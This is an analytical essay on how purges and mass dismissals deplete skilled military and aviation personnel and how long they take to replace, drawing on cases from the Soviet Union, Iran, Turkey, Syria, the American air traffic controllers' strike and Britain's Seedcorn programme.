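Officers who survived the purge had good reason to avoid initiative. The NKVD could treat any operational mistake as deliberate sabotage, so a commander who tried something new risked his life if it failed, whereas following orders gave him an excuse.

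Zakharov and Sonin found that arrests in Stalin's purge were spread across the high command. Over the purge as a whole, generals who had served under Tukhachevsky or the commanders tried with him faced no clearly higher risk than others, so keeping away from suspects gave little protection and hardly any senior officer could feel safe. If Stalin had been tracing a real plot, arrests should have clustered around the plotters. The pattern fits a ruler who had no evidence of a plot and wanted to break up possible alliances in advance.

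Lyall and Zhukov (2024) come closest to measuring the purge's effect in battle. They matched 3,288 purged officers to their former divisions, then compared those divisions' wartime losses. Where the NKVD had arrested more officers, deaths made up a larger share of losses, fewer soldiers fled or surrendered, and fewer received medals.

These results fit fear better than inexperience. Inexperienced officers could also have got more men killed and won fewer medals, but their soldiers would probably have run away or surrendered more often, and these soldiers did so less. Some of that fear came from the war itself, because the NKVD tended to post more of its own men to heavily purged divisions. When Lyall and Zhukov adjusted for this, part of the link with the purge remained.

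The sample is narrow, because only 10.5% of the rifle divisions in the data had existed during the purge and kept their original form until the invasion. Medals are also an imperfect measure of initiative, because commanders have to recommend soldiers for them, and frightened commanders might recommend fewer.

*Fighting for Tyranny* (Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov, 2023), which uses more than 100 million Red Army personnel records, finds a similar pattern among ordinary soldiers. Soldiers from places with more prewar repression were more likely to fight to the death and less likely to shirk, but they received fewer awards for bravery. If fear explains these results, it lasted for years, since the soldiers fought three to eight years after the worst of the terror.

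The Red Army already showed little initiative before 1937. *Of horses and men* quotes Tukhachevsky's report on the 1926 manoeuvres, in which he called initiative "an extremely rare phenomenon" among commanders. The purge made this weakness worse, but nobody has measured by how much.

Stalin may have thought the harm to his army acceptable, since frightened soldiers at least stayed in the line. Lyall and Zhukov (2025), whose main study also covers 75 wars between 1939 and 2011, conclude that such coercion stops some soldiers from fleeing but raises casualties and reduces initiative, and they doubt that an army gains from it overall.

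### Iran: a purge followed by an invasion

Iran's revolution of February 1979 brought to power a government that distrusted the Shah's officers. Mostafa Chamran, the defence minister, said the purge would begin "at the very top" and reach lower ranks later. According to *McNair Paper 48 Chapter 5*, the purge had removed some 12,000 people, most of them officers, by the time Iraq invaded in September 1980.

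The purge accounts for only a small part of the army's shrinkage. The CIA's *Iran*, an intelligence assessment written shortly before the war, reports that the army had shrunk from almost 300,000 people under the Shah to about 150,000. Even if all 12,000 people purged had come from the army, they would make up only 8% of that fall. Most of the others must have left in other ways, such as by deserting or completing their conscription. But because the purge fell mainly on officers, it probably removed a larger share of the army's experience than of its personnel.

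In July 1980 Iran's government uncovered a coup plot among air force officers and others, in which Iraq was also involved. The CIA counted more than 80 officers executed and over 600 people arrested. According to an article for the Atlantic Council, the new rulers particularly distrusted those they called the "Shah's pilots". In September they needed these pilots to fight Iraq. The new Revolutionary Guards could not replace them, because the Guards were poorly trained volunteers and none of them could fly a fighter.

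Iran did not release all of its jailed pilots after Iraq attacked, despite a popular story that it let them out to fly immediately. How many it released, and how soon they flew, is uncertain. Bahman Rahbari, a fighter pilot arrested over the July plot, says in the Iran Human Rights Documentation Center's *Witness Statement* that he spent five years in prison and that his captors tortured him there.

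Iran's air force was bombing Iraq within a day of Iraq's invasion. In April 1981, less than seven months into the war, it raided the H-3 air bases on the far side of Iraq, near the Jordanian border. Another Atlantic Council article credits the raid to the training and equipment the air force had acquired under the Shah. The raid was long and complicated, and Iran still had enough skilled crews to carry it out.

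This could mean that pilots returned quickly, or that the purge had left most of them in place. Both are plausible, and the raid doesn't show which mattered more. If pilots did return, they did so under unusually favorable conditions. A pilot dismissed after the revolution had been out of the cockpit for at most 19 months, and one arrested in July for about ten weeks. He already knew the aircraft, and the attack on his country gave him a reason to fight even for a government he disliked. Iran's experience is therefore better evidence of how fast a recall could go than of how fast one usually does.

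The effects of lost experience are hard to isolate in Iran because equipment was failing at the same time. The CIA judged that only 50% to 75% of the army's armour and other major equipment worked, and only 30% to 50% of its helicopters. American technicians had left and American spare parts had stopped arriving, so even a good crew could be grounded for lack of a part.

There is even less evidence about the effects of fear. Officers had watched the government execute their colleagues, and the CIA reported growing unrest among them. The H-3 raid suggests that fear did not stop crews from carrying out dangerous missions, but headquarters had planned and approved that raid. A frightened officer is more likely to hold back when he has to act without orders, and nobody seems to have measured how often Iranian officers held back in such cases.

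### Turkey: too few pilots for its jets

On 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and air force pilots bombed parliament. The government blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States, and dismissed far more people than had taken part in the plot. About two dozen F-16 pilots joined the coup attempt, according to the Atlantic Council's *Turkey's fighter pilot problems*, but the air force purged more than 300.

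Counts of the dismissed pilots vary widely. The figure was 265 in August 2016, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and later estimates are higher. Proto Thema's *Turkish pilots recalled to plug gaps in depleted air force* (2017) cites Western officials' estimate that about 600 combat pilots, half the total, were dismissed or arrested. This implies a total of about 1,200, close to the 1,275 pilots of all kinds that the air force had before the coup, according to Arabian Aerospace's *Turkey faces serious test over training capabilities*. The estimate of 600 may therefore include transport and helicopter pilots.

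An air force needs more pilots than aircraft so that crews can rest, but two estimates put Turkey below one pilot per F-16 after the dismissals. The Atlantic Council says the ratio fell from more than 1.25 to 0.8, while Arabian Aerospace puts the later figure below 0.4. Turkey had roughly 240 F-16s, so a fall from 1.25 to 0.8 would mean a loss of about 110 squadron pilots, far fewer than the 300 dismissed. Many of the dismissed pilots may have held staff or teaching posts, or the air force may have moved other pilots from such posts into the squadrons. A ratio below 0.4 is plausible if nearly all of the dismissed were squadron pilots, since only 378 pilots were assigned to the F-16 and the older F-4 in May 2016.

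The Turkish air force was already short of pilots before the 2016 coup attempt. A 2012 law cut their compulsory service to 13 years, and 251 experienced pilots resigned before the government changed the rule. By May 2016 the air force lacked 554 pilots, including 190 for fast jets.

The remaining pilots flew longer hours. The University of Plymouth's *The Post-Coup Purge of Turkey's Air Force* (2016) suggested using Turkey's seven tanker aircraft to keep each fighter in the air longer, so that fewer F-16 pilots would have to fly each day. Such measures can keep patrols going but do not produce new pilots, and longer hours leave pilots tired and with less time to teach.

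### Turkey's attempts to get pilots back

In September 2016 the Turkish air force appealed to hundreds of former pilots to return, but few did. Reuters spoke to six eligible pilots, and only one said he would re-register, according to Dawn's *Depleted by coup, Turkish air force seeks to lure back seasoned pilots*. The appeal worked better with people who had a grievance against the Gülenists. Daily Sabah's *Victims of FETÖ returning to air force* (2017) reported that by January 2017 dozens of people whom the movement had allegedly persecuted were back in the air force. The newspaper supports the government, but these officers were plausibly both more willing to return and easier for Erdoğan to trust.

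The government then tried compulsion, ordering 330 former pilots in 2017 to serve four more years or lose their civilian licences. Arabian Aerospace reports that about 40 of some 300 complied. Many had well-paid airline jobs, and they had no assurance of keeping their posts if they returned, because the purge was continuing. Al-Monitor (2017) noted that the air force dismissed 25 more pilots shortly before the decree.

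The United States refused to train Turkish pilots at home. When Turkey turned to Pakistan, which also flies F-16s, the United States blocked that too.

Turkey had also damaged its training system. Ten days after the coup attempt, Erdoğan closed the Air Force Academy, which 19FortyFive calls the backbone of pilot education. By January 2017 the academy was taking students again, including people who had studied aviation at civilian universities, and hundreds had applied. Older students need somewhat less classroom time, but they still have to learn to fly a fighter and then gain experience in a squadron.

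Al-Monitor's columnist estimated in 2016 that recovery would take at least two years. Six years after the coup attempt, the government was still forcing pilots back into service. *Pilot shortage in Turkey* (Proto Thema, 2022) describes a six-year suspension of civilian licences for pilots who refused, and a request from the defence ministry to extend compulsory service from 15 years to 21. Some of the pilots had gone to court and lost, and were looking for jobs with foreign airlines. Proto Thema also cites reports that more than 600 pilots once prosecuted as Gülenists had gradually returned to service. If that is right, the government ended up recalling many of the people it had purged, but Proto Thema does not name the reports, and it is a Greek outlet writing about a rival air force.

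The recovery still has no clear end date. Middle East Forum's *Pilot Purges Following 2016 Coup Attempt Still Weaken Turkish Air Force* says that a shortage of pilots still limits F-16 and F-4 flying, though its author is a harsh critic of the government. In October 2025 Turkey agreed to buy 20 Eurofighter Typhoons from Britain, and retraining pilots to fly them will temporarily take some away from F-16 squadrons. A student who entered the academy in the autumn of 2016 would have needed about four years of study and two of flight training, leaving about four years in a squadron by 2026. The first pilots to start training after the purge should therefore only now be gaining enough experience to teach others.

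Turkey is the clearest example of a purge causing a personnel shortage, because its air force was not expanding at the time and the loss came within months. The loss of experience is harder to measure. An officer from another NATO air force told Proto Thema that there had been real concerns about the quality of Turkish personnel before the coup, and that it had not improved since. The refusals of 2016 and 2017 suggest that former pilots distrusted the government, but they also had good airline salaries to lose. The refusals are also little evidence of whether fear made the pilots who stayed more cautious in the air.

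Turkey's former pilots, like Iran's in 1980, were alive, mostly still flying, and often living in the country. Iraq's invasion brought Iran's pilots back, but Turkey was asking its pilots to leave safe jobs and work for a state that was still arresting their colleagues.

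## Syria since December 2024: a second wholesale dissolution

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad of Syria on 8 December 2024, after nearly 14 years of civil war. Ahmed al-Sharaa, who led the strongest rebel group, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), took charge in Damascus and abolished Assad's army, much as Order 2 had abolished Saddam Hussein's. Unlike the Americans in Iraq, who had no large Iraqi force of their own to replace the old army, Sharaa and his allies had tens of thousands of fighters.

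### What the new rulers abolished

One of the rebels' first acts was to dismiss the whole military, according to The Star's *Loyalty first, expertise second*. Their joint command formally dissolved the armed forces and security agencies on 29 January 2025, according to the EU's asylum agency (EUAA). It did so at the Victory Conference, where rebel commanders also appointed Sharaa president and pledged to merge their own factions into a new army. The government also ended conscription, except in national emergencies.

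Nobody seems to have published a firm count of the people affected. The army had about 220,000 members in 2011, most of them conscripts, and it shrank during the war. The career soldiers matter most for rebuilding. *Building Syria's new army* (Hassan 2025) cites Syrian military sources who estimate that about 70,000 officers and sergeants came from the Alawite minority, to which the Assad family belongs. The total must have been higher, since other communities also supplied officers.

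In the first weeks, former soldiers queued at registration centres to hand in their weapons and military papers, and received temporary identity cards. Registering did not get most of them back into the army. The EUAA reports that the ministry excludes thousands of people who stayed with Assad's forces until the end, and that tens of thousands of trained officers and sergeants are unlikely to get in. By June 2025, Hassan writes, most Alawite officers were on wanted lists. The state was still paying Alawites who had worked for the old forces, but officials were considering stopping their salaries. Iraq's soldiers had protested in 2003 over a similar loss of pay.

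### Factions become divisions

The new Defence Ministry built its army from the groups that had fought Assad. *Toward a Unified National Army*, a study of the ministry's plans, reports that more than 130 factions joined, while other accounts put the number at more than 60. The higher figure probably includes small groups that other authors count as parts of larger coalitions.

By September 2025 the army had 20 active divisions. In *The New Syrian Army*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War, Campa and Carter (2025) call the method used to form them "reflagging". One or more factions took the name of a division or brigade and kept their own fighters and commanders. The government needed cohesive units at once, so it kept together men who had fought side by side for years, which the Coalition Provisional Authority had not done in Iraq.

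This cohesion came with family and local ties. The 62nd Division grew out of a Turkish-backed faction led by Mohammed al-Jassem, known as Abu Amsha, and members of his family hold several brigade-level posts, according to Khaddour's *An Army of “Sons of the Regions”* (2026). Roughly half of the divisions have commanders or factions with roots in the area where they serve. Jaysh al-Islam, which dominated the Damascus suburb of Douma from 2012 to 2018, returned to the area as part of the 70th Division.

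Some of the change was real. Middle East Forum's *What's Left of the Syrian National Army?* reports that after the merger, most checkpoints run by the Syrian National Army, a coalition of Turkish-backed factions, had disappeared from northern Aleppo, along with most of the old insignia.

The government wanted 200,000 soldiers in 20 divisions of 10,000 each. According to the EUAA, the Institute for the Study of War thought this target unfeasible in the near term. In 2025, Hassan estimated that HTS and its allies had about 40,000 fighters, and Porter, in *Steep uphill battle*, put the Syrian National Army at around 70,000. Together, they would have provided about 5,500 men per division. Recruitment drives then brought in tens of thousands more, though some of the original fighters have presumably gone home.

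Most soldiers and commanders start with three weeks of basic training, according to the EUAA, and Islamic instruction is an important part of it. Recruits must have nine years of schooling, be able to read and be physically fit, but the army took former rebels whether or not they met these standards. Iraq gave returning soldiers about the same amount of training during its rushed expansion. Such short training is less of a problem for men who have been fighting for ten years than for new volunteers. The religious teaching may have helped unite the mostly Sunni Arab recruits, but it gave Alawites, Christians and Druze another reason to stay away, and few of them joined.

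The dissolution also removed Damascus's means of controlling its commanders. Under Assad, Khaddour explains, military intelligence officers watched every field commander and gave the capital a second channel for disciplining him. The new government dismantled this system and has not replaced it with anything equivalent, so it often has to negotiate with divisions it formally commands. Many Syrians had good reason to be glad that a system that had protected a dictatorship from coups was gone, but its removal left Sharaa with less control over his generals than Assad had before the war.

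### Trusted associates and defected officers

Thousands of officers had defected during the war. Their professional training and demonstrated opposition to Assad made them obvious candidates to lead the new army. Sharaa instead gave most of the top posts to people close to him. He made the engineer Murhaf Abu Qasra a major general and minister of defence. Several foreign fighters were among the nearly 50 people appointed to senior posts in late December 2024.

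Officials from factions in the north complained to Porter that the appointees "are not specialists, they are not officers, some of them are civilians". These officials wanted posts for their own side, but later evidence supports part of their complaint. The EUAA reports that former HTS commanders held about a third of the command posts in the new divisions, the largest share of any group. Campa and Carter think Sharaa relied on these commanders, some of whom had fought beside him for over a decade, to keep the army loyal to the state and to himself. Personal trust was one of the few forms of control he had left because the old system of surveillance was gone.

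The ministry did recall defected officers, though mostly to less prominent posts. About 2,200 had stayed with the factions, and *Toward a Unified National Army* says more than half of them were back on active duty by early 2026. The ministry had also interviewed about 3,000 others who had taken no part in the fighting since defecting, and had reactivated around 2,000 of them. It announced a figure of more than 2,000 in November 2025. If the two groups do not overlap, the army had recalled over 3,000 trained officers.

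That is a large share of the officers the Syrian army needed. If officers made up 4% of the force, the proportion German planners accepted in the 1930s, an army of 110,000 would need 4,400. The quality of the recalled officers is less certain. Most defections came early in the war, and a captain who left at 30 in 2012 was 43 in 2025 and had spent 13 years outside a regular army. Those who had not fought since defecting may need as long to catch up as Germany's recalled veterans did.

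Faction commanders without professional training must attend a military academy and start as second lieutenants. The ministry can then promote them according to their results, their years of fighting and the rank their post requires. This can let them skip most of the years an officer normally serves before commanding a battalion. Many of these commanders have far more combat experience than American officers of the same rank, but few will have planned supplies or operations for a force of several thousand. The minister has admitted that he also grants some ranks outside these rules.

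Sergeants are being replaced more slowly. In November 2025 the ministry invited defected sergeants to return, expecting about 4,000 applications and hoping the men would pass their practical knowledge on to recruits. The Interior Ministry's first sergeants' course since Assad's fall, with 732 men and women, graduated only on 27 November 2026, according to Wael Mohammed's report for the state news agency SANA, *في الذكرى الثانية لمعركة "ردع العدوان".. تخريج دورة صف الضباط الأولى* (2026).

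Turkey has supplied some of the missing expertise. In August 2025 it signed a military cooperation agreement with Syria that covers advanced training and advice on reorganising the army. Turkey had already shaped and financed the Syrian National Army, so it knew many of the commanders. Campa and Carter regard these ties as both a help and a problem, because Turkey's continued backing for abusive commanders makes them harder to remove. They also expect Syria to reform its army with much less outside support than Iraq had in the late 2000s. Syrians also train in other countries, and four officers died during a joint exercise in Saudi Arabia on 3 December 2026, according to another SANA report, *وزير الدفاع ينعى أربعة من ضباط الجيش العربي السوري استشهدوا في السعودية* (Bouthina Hassan, 2026).

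### The coastal killings of March 2025

In early March 2025 fighters loyal to Assad attacked the new government's forces on the coast, where many Alawites live. Armed groups on the government's side then killed hundreds of people, most of them Alawites. The EUAA links the killings to former Syrian National Army factions, over which Sharaa had only limited control. In May the European Union imposed sanctions on the former faction leaders Abu Amsha and Saif Boulad for their alleged part in the violence, according to Alhurra's *Syria Reshuffles Military Leadership as a Controversial Commander Takes Center Stage*.

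The dissolution probably contributed to the violence on both sides. It left trained men in the Alawite mountains with little prospect of serving again and the government dependent on factions it could not discipline. But it does not explain why those factions wanted to kill civilians. Abu Amsha, a faction commander, was already under American sanctions by August 2023 over allegations that his men had kidnapped Kurds for ransom and seized their homes. Keeping Assad's army would also have been dangerous, because it had spent 14 years making war on much of the population.

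The leaders of the Interior Ministry's forces had worked together before Assad fell, in the administration that HTS ran in the north-western province of Idlib. In March 2025 Syria Revisited, a blog on the country's security forces, judged that the ministry's units were under better command and behaved more professionally than the Defence Ministry's. The existing chain of command seems to have helped, although police and soldiers also had different jobs and recruits. The Interior Ministry's forces had no legal authority over army units, so they could not easily stop them. The government later moved responsibility for internal security from the Defence Ministry to the Interior Ministry.

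Discipline may have improved since then. *Toward a Unified National Army* reports signs of this in the army's January 2026 campaign against the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), the Kurdish-led force that held the north-east. The study is generous to the ministry, but casualty figures also suggest improvement. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, whose figures the EUAA cites, linked government forces to the deaths of 16 civilians between October 2025 and March 2026. Far more died on the coast, though the army faced no comparable Alawite uprising in those later months.

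### Missing specialists and destroyed equipment

Unlike Iraq's occupiers, Sharaa could put local infantry on the streets and at the borders from the first day. But his army was short of pilots, air-defence crews, sailors and staff officers, because the factions had little use for them during the war. An official told Hassan that the ministry would first merge and deploy the factions, and form specialised units such as air defence and armour only in a second phase. Meanwhile, the government was negotiating for Turkey to provide air cover. *Toward a Unified National Army* also lists supply, maintenance, procurement and professional military intelligence among the functions the army still had to build or reform.

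Israel caused part of this weakness. Enab Baladi's *Factionalism threatens unification of Syrian army* notes that Israeli aircraft struck Syrian depots and units intensively just after Assad fell. Within days, Israel's armed forces said they had destroyed 70% to 80% of Syria's strategic weapons. In February 2025 a military source told Porter that perhaps fewer than 20 aircraft of any type were still usable, most of them obsolete, so Syria would have had few aircraft to fly even if it had kept all of Assad's pilots. Israel has also tried to keep heavy weapons out of the area south of Damascus, which would limit any Syrian army there, whoever served in it.

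The weak control over divisions, the untrained commanders and the loss of experienced staff result from the dissolution and from how the government replaced the old army, not from the air strikes. The effects of the dissolution and the strikes are hardest to separate in the air force and air defence, which lost both people and machines. A shortage of crews is difficult to measure while there is so little equipment to operate, and it will become clearer if Turkey or another supplier delivers more.

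### Breaking up the factions in 2026

After relying on whole factions for 18 months, the government began to weaken their leaders. In late June 2026, Syrian media reported a plan to group the divisions under five regional corps, according to *The Syrian Army Reorganization* by the Alma Center, an Israeli research organisation. The center doubts the reform goes very deep, because of who the new corps commanders are.

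The corps did give Damascus somewhere to move faction leaders. In early August the government removed Abu Amsha from command of the 62nd Division and made him deputy commander of a corps, a post that Alhurra's sources called more ceremonial than operational. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights says the government summoned him to Damascus on a pretext and sent troops to take over the division while he was there. A Defence Ministry source denied any dispute. Boulad turned down a desk job at a corps headquarters and resigned as commander of the 76th Division. The leadership of the 80th and 84th divisions also changed. *Syria removes three civil war-era commanders in army shake-up* (Bigot, 2026) reported that three of the commanders who lost their posts were under American sanctions.

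The reshuffle also removed an obstacle to a deal with the SDF. According to the Observatory, the SDF had demanded Abu Amsha's removal before it would go further with its integration. The government had first insisted that SDF members join as individuals. After the fighting of January 2026 it accepted four brigades as whole units, and they formally joined in May. On 25 August, three weeks after the reshuffle, the country took what the SANA article *Syrie : l'intégration des FDS dans les institutions de l'État renforce la souveraineté* (Shatta, 2026) called a decisive step towards unifying its institutions. Damascus was thus weakening some faction leaders' hold on their men while letting the SDF keep its local commanders.

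By mid-September the effort had reached its hardest stage, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria's New Army* (2026), because the factions still had their own commanders, local loyalties and sources of money. Ali, in *تعدُّد الولاءات وغياب العقيدة*, an article for the Lebanese newspaper Al-Akhbar, argued that the change from faction to institution had not yet begun. That is too strong, because in August the government took a division from one of its most powerful commanders without open fighting. But replacing him did not necessarily change whom his brigade leaders and soldiers trust.

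The government hopes that officers from its new academies will eventually replace the faction leaders. Khaddour warns that the wait may give the factions time to strengthen their local ties. On the American promotion timetable, a lieutenant commissioned in 2026 would become a major between 2035 and 2037. Until then, Syria will have to find most of its mid-grade leaders among former rebels and recalled defectors, unless it takes back officers who stayed with Assad.

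## American air traffic controllers and British patrol aircrew: losing and preserving skilled crews

On 3 August 1981 American air traffic controllers went on strike, which is illegal for federal employees. About 11,400 of a workforce of 17,272 walked out, according to *Air Traffic Control System*, an early study by the National Transportation Safety Board. President Reagan gave them two days to return, then dismissed those who stayed out and barred them indefinitely from the job. In 2010 Britain scrapped its maritime patrol aircraft, which hunt submarines, leaving their crews with nothing to fly. Neither country had been invaded or had lost its government, so these cases show more clearly than Iraq or Syria how long it takes just to replace lost skills.

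### Keeping American aircraft moving

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, kept the system going in the first days with about 3,000 supervisors and 2,000 non-striking controllers, according to Time's *Turbulence in the Tower*. Within three weeks the armed forces had lent it 808 controllers. Their training was equal to the FAA's, but the agency certified them on each position before letting them direct civil traffic. It also asked recent retirees to return, mostly for desk jobs, and moved controllers from small airports to large ones. Even so, it could handle only 75% to 83% of the airlines' earlier schedules.

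The borrowed controllers helped much more in airport towers than in the en route centres, which direct aircraft flying between airports. Fewer than 50 military controllers were available for the centres, and there were no smaller centres to transfer people from. Five years later, the centres were still the worst-staffed part of the system.

Traffic recovered quickly, reaching about 100% of its earlier level by the end of 1982 with only about half the earlier workforce, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-83-35 through -43*. The safety board judged from the accident record that the system had operated safely, but it thought the margin of safety was too thin. The FAA had kept traffic moving partly by using staff who normally monitored the system to direct aircraft. Supervisors were directing aircraft nearly full-time, so they could not watch for mistakes or tired controllers.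 Only 46% of the radar facilities that could record their data were doing so, because many of the specialists who set up the recording were directing aircraft too.

### The forecasts and the recovery

In August 1981 the transportation secretary, Drew Lewis, said that traffic might have to stay below its former level for as long as 21 months and that the FAA would need 7,500 new controllers. In December the FAA (1981) told its staff that the initial recovery should be complete within three years and airport towers should be back to normal by early 1983. These forecasts were fairly accurate about traffic, as the FAA lifted the last special restrictions in December 1983, seven months later than Lewis's longest estimate.

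The number of fully qualified controllers, those certified to work every position in their area, took much longer to recover. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, tracked this number for a decade. The table combines figures from a GAO official's testimony, *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities* (McLure, 1986), with figures from GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991).

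| Date | Fully qualified controllers | Share of the number before the strike |
|---|---|---|
| July 1981 | 13,205 | 100% |
| Just after the strike | 3,400 or 5,000 | 26% or 38% |
| September 1985 | 8,300 | 63% |
| 1988 | 9,858 | 75% |
| 1989 | 10,232 | 77% |
| September 1990 | 10,824 | 82% |

The lower figure for the aftermath comes from the 1986 testimony and the higher one from the 1991 audit, which does not explain the difference.

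Some of the delay was deliberate. The FAA had decided that the 16,200 controllers it employed before the strike were more than it needed, and it set a new goal of about 12,500, which it reached in 1985. But a third of those were still trainees. The agency wanted at least 75% of the controllers at every facility to be fully qualified. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1986) found that none of the 20 en route centres it studied met that target, and that the average was 53%.

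The GAO overstated the FAA's recovery when it wrote in 1991 that the agency had essentially rebuilt its workforce, which at 17,200 was comparable in size to that of 1981. The new total included 2,204 supervisors, whereas the 1981 total had left supervisors out. Without them, the FAA had about 15,000 controllers and trainees, some 1,200 fewer than before the strike, and air traffic had grown by almost 30%.

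The FAA was then adding about 500 fully qualified controllers a year. At that rate, it would have passed its old total around 1995. According to Jetwhine (2026), an aviation blog that quotes FAA testimony from 2008, the agency considered itself fully staffed by 1992. It had about 14,500 controllers in 1996, not counting supervisors, and had hired only 611 people in the previous four years, so most of the 14,500 must have finished training. The number of fully qualified controllers was therefore probably close to its old level by the mid-1990s. The FAA took between 11 and 15 years to restore its skilled workforce, although it had restored traffic in less than two and a half.

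### Why training replacements took so long

Before the strike, a new controller needed four to five years to qualify fully. Afterwards the government waived the minimum time in each pay grade, which cut the training period by about half. The certification tests stayed the same, but trainees took them with less experience. In GAO's later survey, *Aviation Safety*, most controllers thought that trainees were not learning enough about bad weather, emergencies and backup systems. The safety board had noticed a similar problem in 1983, when new controllers had learned the job in lighter traffic than they would later handle.

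Full staffing took 11 years after the strike, much longer than even the original training time, mainly because so many trainees dropped out. The FAA had planned to lose 35% of them but lost about half. Its academy, which screened recruits for a few months, lost 42%. Of those who graduated, the airport facilities lost another 15% and the en route centres 35%. McLure (1986), in *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing Issues*, put the total loss among people hired for the centres at about 60%, so a centre needed about 250 recruits to gain 100 controllers. Almost 28,000 people entered the academy's screening during the years of rebuilding, according to the testimony in Jetwhine.

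The FAA blamed these losses mainly on the recruits, fewer of whom had aviation experience than before the strike, and on flaws in how it gave the entrance test. The agency was also hiring far more people than usual and may have had to accept some it would once have rejected.

Retirements also slowed the recovery. At the New York centre, which handles traffic in some of the country's busiest airspace, 26 of the 44 supervisors were eligible to retire at the end of 1985, and their replacements would have to come from the centre's qualified controllers. It had 344 qualified controllers before the strike and 158 four years later. In June 1986 McLure calculated that, at the rate the en route centres were gaining qualified controllers, they would need about nine more years to reach the FAA's standard.

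The hurried hiring also led to a later wave of retirements. More than 10,000 people joined after the strike, and many of them became eligible to retire at about the same time. According to a later FAA staffing plan, retirements peaked at 828 in 2007. This large group hired together moved through the FAA much as West Germany's missing age groups had moved up through its army.

### The controllers who could have come back

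The FAA could have refilled many posts with people who had already done the job. About 500 dismissed controllers won their posts back on appeal between August 1981 and January 1985. In GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1986), 47 of them reported needing 4.1 months on average to requalify, while managers gave an average of 6.1 months for 142 people. New recruits at that time needed about three years to qualify.

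The managers' average leaves out 19 people who did not requalify. Some of them may have resigned or moved, but even if all 19 failed, the failure rate would be 12% of the people the managers reported on, compared with about half of new recruits. The reinstated controllers were returning to their old facilities after less than three and a half years, and people who had been away longer might have done worse. On the other hand, the training may have taken less time than the averages suggest. One controller said he had waited nine months to requalify but spent only 160 hours in on-the-job training, because his facility had no organised programme.

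In the GAO's survey of dismissed controllers, 94% expressed at least a moderate interest in returning, and 70% were earning less than they would have at the FAA. The auditors had drawn a sample of 800 but had usable addresses for only about 475, so five years after the strike the government had already lost touch with about 40% of the people it might have wanted to recall. Those the auditors could not find had probably moved more often, and may have been less keen to return or harder to recruit.

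A bill in Congress would have rehired at least 500 former air traffic controllers in each of two years, about as many as the FAA was then gaining each year through training. The head of the FAA opposed it, saying that retraining would take about a year, rehiring would hurt morale, and the controllers' age and time away would endanger safety. About 60% of the workforce at the time and 85% of facility managers also opposed rehiring.

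The experience of the reinstated controllers provides some evidence about these objections. About half of their colleagues said morale had suffered when they came back, but only 30% said it was still suffering in 1986. Fewer than 10% thought the reinstated controllers had made the system less safe. The objection about morale had some basis, but the problem seems to have faded with time. A survey of morale could not settle the government's further objection that rehiring the strikers would make the next illegal strike less risky for those who joined it.

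President Clinton's administration lifted the ban in August 1993, and the FAA began rehiring in 1995, when it needed few new people. According to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1997), the dismissed controllers made up most of the candidates, but FAA officials expected many to retire within a few years of returning. People with earlier experience, including former military controllers, were taking one to two years to qualify, compared with two to four for beginners. Recalling experienced controllers was therefore still faster than training beginners, but by much less than in the early 1980s. Some of this narrowing may have come from placing people in unfamiliar facilities rather than from lost skills.

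### Britain's aircrew without aircraft

Britain's patrol crews fared better than the American controllers because Britain planned for their return. The government retired its Nimrod MR2 aircraft in 2010 and that autumn cancelled their replacement, the Nimrod MRA4. It had already spent more than £4 billion on the new aircraft, which FlightGlobal reports was a year from entering service. Frigates, helicopters and other aircraft took over some of the work. In Parallel Parliament's *Maritime Surveillance Debate* (2013), an MP recalled the government's admission that no combination of them could fully close the gap.

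The crews soon scattered. Some moved to other types of aircraft and many left the Royal Air Force, a few for the oil industry, according to Halldale's *The Kipper Fleet Rises Again*. But from 2011 the air force placed a small group of former Nimrod crew in patrol units of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, under a programme called Seedcorn. In the financial year 2012–13 the programme involved 33 people and cost £3.2 million, according to a Flight International report quoted in SLDinfo's *Canada, the UK and the Seedcorn Program* (2017). That is a little under £100,000 a person. The UK Defence Journal later put the expected average cost at £2.4 million a year for five years, including pay.

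A defence minister told the House of Lords in March 2012 that Seedcorn was meant to maintain "highly perishable skills", according to a copy of his answer in *Project Seedcorn*, a thread on a pilots' forum. He listed hunting submarines, attacking ships, search and rescue, and gathering intelligence at sea. When another questioner asked how long it would take to restore such skills from nothing, the ministry would not give a timetable. It said that building a qualified and experienced cadre usually took a long time and that Seedcorn would reduce the delay, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*.

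The largest group, about 20 people, worked with the US Navy's new P-8 Poseidon. FlightGlobal reported in 2015 that Seedcorn crews served in test squadrons and took no part in their hosts' front-line operations. This limited their experience of tracking real submarines but let them learn an aircraft Britain did not yet own. When Britain decided in late 2015 to buy nine Poseidons, it already had people who could fly and operate them.

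Captain Tony Rossi, who managed the US Navy's P-8 programme, said at the 2016 Farnborough air show that the British crews were among his navy's most capable operators. He said they had three to five years' experience and about 1,000 hours on the aircraft, and that Britain would not be "starting from a crawl", the UK Defence Journal reported. Rossi's programme had helped to sell the aircraft, but the hours are plausible, since the RAF later gave badges to two Seedcorn airmen who had each flown 1,000 hours on it.

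The first British Poseidon landed in Scotland on 4 February 2020, according to Boeing (2020), and the ninth arrived in January 2022. Nobody seems to have published an account of what the crews had to relearn, but judging by the numbers, it was probably a lot. A Poseidon usually carries about nine people, so 33 people could crew fewer than four aircraft, with nobody left over to teach. The Seedcorn group was meant to help train everyone else, according to Shephard Media's *Farnborough 2016* (2016). The new fleet also needed ground crews, and DE&S, the ministry's purchasing agency, has a contract with Boeing worth more than £230 million that covers support for the aircraft and training for air and ground crews.

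It is hard to say how much time Seedcorn saved. Britain could have sent beginners to train with the US Navy during the more than four years between the decision to buy the aircraft and the first arrival. But they would have come back with much less experience, and few could have taught others. Ten years of Seedcorn would cost roughly £30 million at the published rates, only 1% of the £3 billion that RUSI, a British defence research institute, gives as the cost of the Poseidons over their first ten years in service.

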